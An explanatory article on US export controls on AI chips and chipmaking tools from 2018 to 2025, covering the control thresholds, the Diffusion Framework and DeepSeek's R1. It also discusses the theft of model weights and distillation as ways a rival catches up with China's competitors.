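# Chip Export Controls and Criminal Penalties for Copying AI Models as Ways to Slow AI Competition with China

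## AI chips, model weights and the idea of slowing a rival

Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. Since 2025 American officials and members of Congress have also sought to stop the copying of American AI models. Both efforts rest on the idea that AI capability depends on inputs that American and allied firms control, so a government that withholds those inputs can keep a rival some distance behind. How well this works depends a good deal on the input, because very few factories can make advanced chips, while a finished AI model is a file that can be copied.

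### Why AI takes so many chips

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of words takes a great deal of arithmetic, nearly all of it simple multiplication and addition that can be done at the same time. AI chips do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The industry calls this computing power "compute."

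Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI's inputs, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable at a given time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, training Grok 4 would take about 40,000 years on one H100 and a little under five months on 100,000 of them.

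Besides training, developers need chips for research experiments and for inference, the work of answering users once a model is finished. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts all of these uses together in "H100 equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million of them and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, probably had more than a million. The record size of a single AI data centre has doubled about every seven months. According to Epoch AI, the largest held the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 760,000 in late May 2026.

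AI chips stay useful for years after their release. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A country cut off from new chips keeps the ones it has, so the effect should grow gradually as those chips age and rivals replace theirs.

### Who makes them

Nvidia designed the chips that provided over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google, Amazon and AMD designed most of the rest. All four send their designs to one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United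 States make most of this memory. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package. To print the finest circuits, chip factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging limited AI chip output in 2025. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM (by value) and of its advanced packaging capacity that year, but only about 12 per cent of the advanced processor silicon. A country trying to build its own supply of AI chips therefore needs memory and packaging as well as a decent processor.

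Many of the key firms are also not American. The US government can refuse to let Nvidia ship a chip, but to block a Dutch machine or Korean memory it needs either an ally's consent or a rule that claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, lost access to TSMC under US controls and now has its Ascend AI chips made outside this chain. Ascend chips accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

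### What weights are

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. According to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it awkward but possible to smuggle out of a company's network. Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security and once sat on OpenAI's board, says a thief gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and can modify the model or build on it.

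Most American companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send questions and receive answers. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and the files are easy to copy. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (another name for weights). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or between four and five bits per parameter. Downloading it over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours. On the day of the release, seven providers were already selling access to K3 through one online marketplace.

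Running the copy still requires AI chips. Moonshot recommends linked systems of 64 or more for K3, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, and serving millions of users takes many more. Chip controls therefore still constrain someone who has stolen a model, though far less than they constrain someone who has to train one.

### How a follower catches up

A company that is behind can do its own research with its own compute. Controls on chips, memory and chipmaking machines act on this route. They reduce the number of experiments a lab can run and the size of the models it can train, but they don't restrict talent or published papers, and they give the lab a strong reason to economise on compute. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, describes Chinese labs doing this. They rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs,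 in which only part of the network works on each token (a word or piece of a word). Leung (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* that the active part of Kimi K3 is about 50 billion parameters, less than 2 per cent of the whole. A lab can also get around the controls by buying smuggled chips or renting chips in a data centre abroad.

A rival that steals a model's weights can skip the research needed to produce them. The first defence is the security of the company that holds the file, backed by criminal law on hacking and trade secrets. The think tank RAND called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation in 2024, because so much data, research and compute goes into them. A company can at least keep weights on a few guarded servers. Research insights are harder to protect because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and RAND notes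 that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Toner adds that such a secret may be a single sentence long and often spreads when a researcher changes jobs. A stolen insight does not give a rival a finished model, but it makes the rival's own research cheaper, and chip rules do not cover it.

The remaining route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 to shrink their own models. Their small "student" model learned from the probabilities that the large "teacher" model gave to every possible answer, which carry more information than the top answer alone. An outsider using an API gets mostly text and trains on that.

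Distillation is a legitimate technique. Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have accused Chinese competitors of large-scale distillation that violates the provider's terms, usually through disguised accounts. Even then, the developer still has to build and train a separate model with its own weights. Toner says that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip phases of the work but not steal an entire model, and that public information is not enough to determine how much it has helped Chinese labs.

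Policies against distillation target access through checks on who opens an account, limits on suspicious use, warnings shared between companies, and penalties for those caught. Chip controls may also help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, argues that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. This is plausible because training the student model requires chips, but the paper doesn't say how much compute is needed.

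### Licences, blacklists, sanctions and crimes

Four legal tools come up again and again in this field, and news reports often blur them.

| Tool | Who decides | What it does | What the government has to show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export licence | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | An exporter needs permission to send a controlled item to certain destinations | Nothing about the buyer's conduct; the rule attaches to the item and where it is going |
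| Entity List | A committee of several departments, with Commerce in the chair | Exports to a listed organisation need a licence, which BIS usually refuses | Reasonable cause to believe that the organisation acts, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests |
| Sanction under emergency economic powers | The president declares an emergency; the Treasury usually names the targets | Freezes the target's property under US jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with it | An administrative finding that the target fits the president's order |
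| Criminal prosecution | The Justice Department brings charges; a court decides | Prison, fines, forfeiture | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, unless the defendant pleads guilty |

The US government can sanction a foreign firm without a criminal conviction, even if the firm has broken no American law. No jury hears the evidence, some of which may be secret. The firm can ask to be removed from the sanctions list or sue, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security. It can also carry on at home much as before if it can do without American suppliers, customers and banks. Sanctions and the Entity List are quick and work against companies that will never appear in an American courtroom, which is why officials like them and critics distrust them.

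A criminal conviction requires a defendant whom the authorities can reach and a much higher standard of proof than administrative measures do. In January 2026 a court found Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, guilty of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Toner describes this as the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal statute on stolen trade secrets. Violating administrative restrictions can also be a crime. The government can prosecute someone who wilfully ships controlled chips without a licence, or knowingly does business with a sanctioned firm, even if the firm they dealt with has never been charged.

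A breach of contract is less serious than any of these. If a customer distils a model against the provider's terms of service, the provider can close the account or sue, but the breach alone does not make the customer a criminal. It is an open legal question whether some distillation also counts as taking trade secrets by improper means.

### What it means to be ahead

People usually state the American lead over China as the number of months since American models first had the capability that Chinese models have now. Measuring this requires putting different models on one scale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, does this with a method from school testing. Each model *i* gets a capability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into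 a probability. CAISI fits the scores to results from many tests, then looks up when American models first reached the Chinese model's current score.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on the tests used. CAISI (2026) examined V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked about two months behind. CAISI's figure seems more reliable because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, which a developer cannot easily train for. It is also close to Epoch AI's independent estimate that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to 14. Kimi K3 then cast doubt on these estimates in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026)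 reported that it had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, on the text ranking of the comparison site Arena. One ranking is weak evidence that the American lead is gone, but it does show that estimates of the lag can quickly become outdated.

Any such estimate of the lag in months covers only released models, and American labs have stronger ones that they have not released. Also, if progress at the frontier speeds up, a follower who stays seven months behind falls further behind in capability.

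The United States has a far stronger position in chips than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. It also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Chan. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a congressional commission, counts over 100,000 models derived from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Yet Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. America's seven-to-one advantage in chips has so far coincided with a lead of well under a year in models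 and no clear lead in downloads. Claims that a policy "preserves America's lead" should therefore specify whether they mean chips, models, downloads or revenue.

### What supporters want the lead for

Supporters want both to stay ahead of China and to gain time for safety, and Anthropic argues for both aims. It says that the Chinese government would use the most powerful AI for repression and military advantage, so democracies have to stay in front. It also argues that in a close race companies would release models without proper safety testing and governments would be afraid to regulate, while a wide lead would leave time for more care. The company thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It competes with the Chinese labs for customers, so it would benefit from these measures itself. A lead would serve the safety aim only if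 the leader used the extra months for safety work instead of going faster, which the export rules don't require.

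## The chip controls from 2018 to January 2025

Before 2022, the United States mostly restricted China's chip industry one machine or one company at a time. The law behind these measures is the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed in August 2018. The act gives BIS most of its authority and lets it put a rule into force without first publishing a draft for comment, as BIS did with every major chip rule of the period.

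### One machine and one company

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which had ordered it for about $150 million. American officials then pressed the Dutch to stop the sale. The Dutch did not renew the licence when it expired in mid-2019, and ASML never delivered the machine. SMIC could still print fine circuits with older deep-ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times, but the extra passes add cost and ruin more chips.

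BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, which cut it off from American parts but not from the chips that TSMC made for it in Taiwan. In 2020 BIS stopped those sales by widening the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses such technology or equipment, so TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

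The Huawei case showed that Washington could stop a foreign supplier from selling to a foreign customer. But a blacklist covers only the companies it names, so other Chinese companies could still buy the chips that Huawei could not.

### Sullivan's argument for the largest possible lead

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave the reasoning for a broader policy in a speech on 16 September 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. He argued that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips.

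The two aims lead to different rules. Under a sliding scale, the legal limit rises with the frontier. Each time American firms release a new generation, an older one becomes available to China, so the gap stays roughly constant and Chinese customers keep buying American products. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the government has no reason to raise the limit, and the gap widens every year as the frontier advances. A government with this aim can also always find a reason for another restriction, because it has set no target, such as a two-generation lead, at which it would stop.

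Sullivan also said that the sanctions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could harm an adversary and weaken its forces over time, as well as prevent sales. His remarks on export controls did not mention China, but the rule that followed three weeks later dealt almost entirely with China.

### The rule of October 2022

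In late August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notified Nvidia and AMD that they would need licences to ship certain chips to China, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. BIS followed on 7 October with a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to anyone in China. BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

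The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its processing score, the number of operations per second in trillions times the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition reflects how developers train large models. They spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly share intermediate results, so slow data exchange leaves chips idle.

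The rule also covered supercomputers, defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is less than half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. About 5,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips would reach the 64-bit threshold. An exporter who knew that a controlled chip or computer would go into such a machine in China needed a licence, even if the item would not otherwise have required one.

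To reach foreign factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers. It also extended the existing rule for blacklisted companies to 28 Chinese organisations, including supercomputing centres, universities and the AI firms SenseTime and Megvii. BIS explained that conventional controls would miss many supercomputer parts because they use American technology but are made outside the United States.

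The last part of the rule required exporters to get a licence to supply any item under American jurisdiction to a Chinese plant that made advanced chips. These were logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, DRAM (a computer's working memory) at 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage chips with 128 or more layers. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such a plant, even with wholly foreign equipment. SMIC had been making 14-nanometre chips since 2019, so the rule covered existing Chinese production as well as future advances.

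### From data sheet to licence requirement

BIS renamed the processing score total processing performance (TPP) in 2023 and defined it like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps (A × B + C) that the chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this number by two because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The speeds on their data sheets already include the doubling, so the calculation is the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts. Data sheets often also list a speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. The rule ignores this figure, which is typically twice as high.

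Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits it does 624 trillion, which gives the same TPP. The H100 does 989 trillion at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 15,800. The table also includes the A800 and H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Performance density, which BIS introduced in 2023, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

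| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.9 | No | No |

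The A800, which Nvidia announced in November 2022, is an A100 with slower links. Nvidia cut their speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, which kept the chip's total well below 600 even with the 64 gigabytes a second of its connection to the host computer. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so the A800 needed no licence, although its TPP was still above 4,800. Nvidia then slowed the H100's links in the same way to make the H800, which kept the H100's full TPP of about 15,800. Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip with three times the processing power of the forbidden A100.

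Slower links between chips hinder training somewhat, but engineers can design a training run so that the chips exchange less data or exchange it while calculating. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

### The revision of October 2023

A year after the first rule, BIS conceded the point. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered nearly comparable capability for training AI models. It dropped the link-speed condition and set these limits for data-centre chips:

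| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 (if TPP is under 4,800) | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

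The A800 and H800 immediately fell under the controls because their TPP was above 4,800, which was now enough on its own to restrict a chip. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the H100 at almost ten times the TPP thresholds. That is correct for the 1,600 threshold, but the H100's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

The limit on performance density closes a different loophole. With a TPP limit alone, a manufacturer could sell several small chips in place of one large one. If Nvidia had divided the A100 design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so the density would stay at 6.0 and each chip would still need a licence. If Nvidia had divided it into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and would not need one. The buyer would have to connect four times as many chips, which costs money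 and slows the system down.

Nvidia designed its next product for China, the H20, to fall below the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent under the 2,400 line. The limits that start at a TPP of 1,600 applied only to chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's was 2.9 because its die is as large as the H100's but uses only a fraction of that die's processing power. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification.

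The H20 was still a very good chip for some purposes. It had the H100's fast links and 96 gigabytes of memory that could deliver about 4 terabytes of data a second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. A chip has to read a language model's active weights from memory to produce each new word, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer users. The 2023 thresholds did not measure memory, so sales of the H20 continued until the Trump administration required a licence in April 2025.

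A fixed limit also covers more ordinary products as technology improves. BIS exempted chips not meant for data centres only if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, has a TPP of about 5,300 and so required a notification before export to China.

The 2023 rule also covered more buyers. Citing reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips and were running data centres abroad, BIS extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It would normally approve sales there unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Sales to such buyers needed a licence anywhere in the world. The rule did not stop Chinese customers from renting chips in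 someone else's data centre, although BIS asked cloud companies for ideas on how to check who their customers were.

Forty-three parties had commented on the 2022 rule. One complained that only a small group of experts could understand it and that smaller firms would give up lawful trade to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disagreed, but it simplified the calculation and replaced a catch-all clause with a list. Other commenters wanted more time before rules took effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, though those buyers had a year to stockpile chips while the A800 and H800 were legal.

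### Chipmaking tools and memory

Limits on finished chips do not stop Huawei from designing its own. To hold back Chinese production, the United States also had to control the equipment Chinese factories buy. It depended on its allies for this, because ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still supply the customers that American toolmakers lost under the October 2022 rule. After months of talks, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines in September. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its own equipment rules in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), issued alongside the new chip thresholds.

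The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was also willing to let existing Chinese equipment wear out. When a commenter asked it to allow spare parts for machines that had reached China lawfully before October 2022, BIS refused, saying that withholding parts would make the controls more effective. Under the old sliding scale, BIS would have had little reason to refuse, because the machines were already within the permitted gap.

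In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 names to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS says the software controls cover programs that allow less advanced machines to produce advanced chips. Chinese plants had been relying on that approach since they lost the prospect of getting EUV machines. BIS also issued two more foreign direct product rules, one for chipmaking equipment and one for certain companies on the Entity List.

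The same package controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time. A memory stack now needed a licence if it could deliver more than 2 gigabytes of data a second for each square millimetre of its area, a measure called bandwidth density, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes an exception for memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 if an American or allied company shipped it directly to a packaging site.

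The official text names no products, but simple arithmetic shows which ones could qualify for the exception. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* divides the bandwidth of an HBM2E stack, 461 gigabytes a second, by an estimated area of 100 to 125 square millimetres. The result is between 3.7 and 4.6 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which is too high. HBM2, by then eight years old, comes out at about 3.1 and could still qualify. HBM3 and everything newer are far above the limit. The rule covered all three major producers, Micron and the two Korean companies.

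The control covered memory stacks on their own but not stacks already built into a finished processor. Huawei could no longer buy HBM3 for its Ascend chips without a licence, but any Chinese internet company could buy an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of it.

### The Diffusion Framework

One week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the chip controls to the whole world. It announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025. The framework sorted countries into three groups:

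| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Almost unrestricted |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and others; Macau under the same policy | Presumption of denial |
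| Everyone else | Well over 100 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland | Normal approval up to a national cap |

The list of allies is from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Each country in the last group was capped at a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) converts this to roughly 50,000 H100s, which matches the calculation above (790 million / 15,824 = 49,924). The largest data centre in the world already held more than that in August 2024. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that every country in the group got the same allocation, so India's was no larger than Luxembourg's. Chips below the control threshold, such as the H20, did not count toward the cap.

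Large data-centre operators could avoid the national caps by qualifying for a special authorisation. To operate worldwide, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. If it had a million H100s, it would have needed 500,000 in the United States and another 250,000 there or in allied countries. It could have put the remaining 250,000 elsewhere, with at most 70,000 in any one country. Companies with headquarters outside the allied group could apply for a narrower authorisation to build in particular countries, with its own limits. Small orders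 were exempt. The framework also placed the weights of the most powerful unpublished models under export control.

The framework addressed a weakness of the 2023 rule, under which BIS judged foreign buyers one at a time, even though a smuggler's front company can look respectable. A national cap limits how many chips can leak through a country even if BIS fails to spot the front companies. The framework also had an aim that had little to do with smuggling. Sullivan said at its launch that it would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries. The policy now covered India, Poland and Saudi Arabia as well as China. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it sweeping and interventionist because it dictated where chips could go, how many, and under what security conditions.

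Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the framework, calling it essential to competing with China and stopping smuggling. Opponents thought that countries with a cap would turn to Chinese suppliers. This objection was weak in 2025, when Huawei could barely supply its home market, but stronger for the years after. Companies had 120 days to comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework was never really tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it would not enforce the rule.

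### The first arguments for and against

Supporters of the controls point out that China can buy EUV machines, leading-edge manufacturing and the newest memory only from the United States and its partners, so a joint refusal to sell is effective. But the group can break up, since foreign firms bear much of the cost of a policy made in Washington. Commenters on the 2022 rule warned that some of these firms would redesign their products to contain no American technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that it shared concerns about controls that only the United States applies. Japan and the Netherlands joined within a year, which is evidence that the chokepoint works, but also that it depends on countries other than the United States.

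The Bureau of Industry and Security officially justified the controls on military grounds, citing nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, battlefield planning and mass surveillance in its 2022 rule. There was a precedent for this concern, since China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors in its Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which the US government believed were being used for nuclear weapons work. The concern about large AI models was more of a forecast that they could improve weapons design and military decisions.

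Critics answer that most weapons run on older chips and that a ban on all Chinese buyers punishes a large civilian industry to stop a few military buyers. Sullivan's dishwasher story partly supports them, since Russia's weapons evidently worked with such chips. BIS replied that China deliberately merges civilian and military research, so an exporter often cannot tell who will use a chip. This is a good reason not to rely on buyers' promises, but it would also justify banning almost any useful technology, so it cannot determine which technologies to ban.

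The third argument is that a limit that barely affects anyone in its first year can become severe as the rest of the world moves to faster chips and larger training runs. Nvidia's A100 was 4 per cent above the limit of 4,800 TPP. The H100 was at 3.3 times the limit, and the B200, announced in 2024, is at 7.5 times, with a TPP of about 36,000. The compute used in frontier training runs was growing even faster. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which helps a lab with a fixed supply of chips. The argument is therefore strongest when the goal is to stay ahead at the frontier, where everyone has the efficient methods and the leader also has more chips. It is much weaker when the goal is to keep China from any particular capability, because the compute needed for that falls every year.

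Chip companies objected that they would lose the revenue that pays for research. Nvidia told investors in August 2022 that the new licence requirement put about $400 million of sales in that quarter at risk. A member of Congress passed on a similar warning from a constituent, who expected foreign and Chinese products to fill the gap. The reply is that demand elsewhere more than made up for the loss. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, and its research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion. But no one could have counted on such a boom in 2022, and the objection would have been stronger without it.

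The other early objection was that the controls would push China to become self-sufficient. Beijing had been subsidising chipmakers since long before 2022, but Chinese internet companies still preferred Nvidia. The controls gave them a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and their orders help pay for Huawei's next chips. Supporters reply that this is why the rules also cover chipmaking tools and memory, without which Chinese firms cannot quickly replace Nvidia. That reply fits the rules of 2025 better than those of 2022, because for 26 months after the first chip rule, most Chinese companies could still legally import the high-bandwidth memory they needed to build substitutes.

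## From bans to licensed sales, January 2025 to summer 2026

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released a similar model, o1, in September 2024. R1 came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model from the month before, and said V3's final training run cost under $6 million. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's share price fell 17 per cent in a day.

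Over the following year the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allowed them again, and then approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Both sides of the debate cited R1 in their arguments.

### R1 as a test of the controls

In January 2025, many people concluded that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that they might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to do more with less compute. DeepSeek's technical paper on V3 gives this argument some support. The H800's slow links threatened to hold up training, so DeepSeek's programmers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic between chips, which an American lab with H100s had less reason to do.

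The $6 million leaves out earlier research and trial runs, which much of the press coverage did not make clear. DeepSeek multiplied 2.79 million chip-hours, a little under two months on its roughly 2,000 H800s, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published that January, and argued that it was unremarkable. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. Amodei also judged V3 to be enough worse than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again, bringing it to about an eighth of Sonnet's. Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million to $50 million,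 V3 should have cost $4 million to $6 million, which is about what DeepSeek reported.

The result depends heavily on the guess that costs fall fourfold a year. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, the same calculation gives $9 million to $15 million, and DeepSeek looks well ahead of the trend. Amodei thinks progress has sped up since then, and the older estimate ignores better hardware, so the true rate is probably nearer his figure. But nobody had measured the rate well, so calling DeepSeek "on trend" is a judgement.

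DeepSeek's total stock of chips matters more than the cost of one training run. SemiAnalysis reported that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei put their cost at around $1 billion and guessed that the big American AI companies had two or three times as many, though he said nobody could be certain of the report. If the report was right, DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals, but not by much. It could also have bought most of them lawfully. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023 and the H20 still was, so only the H100s would have required smuggling. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the export rules.

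R1 was therefore mainly a test of the 2022 rule, which allowed sales of the H800 and plainly did not stop a talented lab. R1 is weak evidence about the stricter 2023 rule, because the chips that Chinese companies had bought earlier were still good. Amodei took DeepSeek's mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have owned only H100s. That seems too generous to the controls, because the flaw in the 2022 rule let DeepSeek acquire H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s.

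His case for tightening the controls was about later models. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that a smuggling network can hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $100 billion. He did not think cheaper training weakened the case, because companies spend the savings on training better models. He also wanted the government to ban the H20. A reader who posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China could steal the first such models almost at once. Another reader thought China would probably still lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale.

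### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia, which had built up stock for Chinese customers, took a $4.5 billion charge. A month later the administration loosened controls on other countries by declining to enforce the Diffusion Framework, which it said burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. Officials preferred to negotiate chip sales one country at a time, and Trump announced a large data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates that same week.

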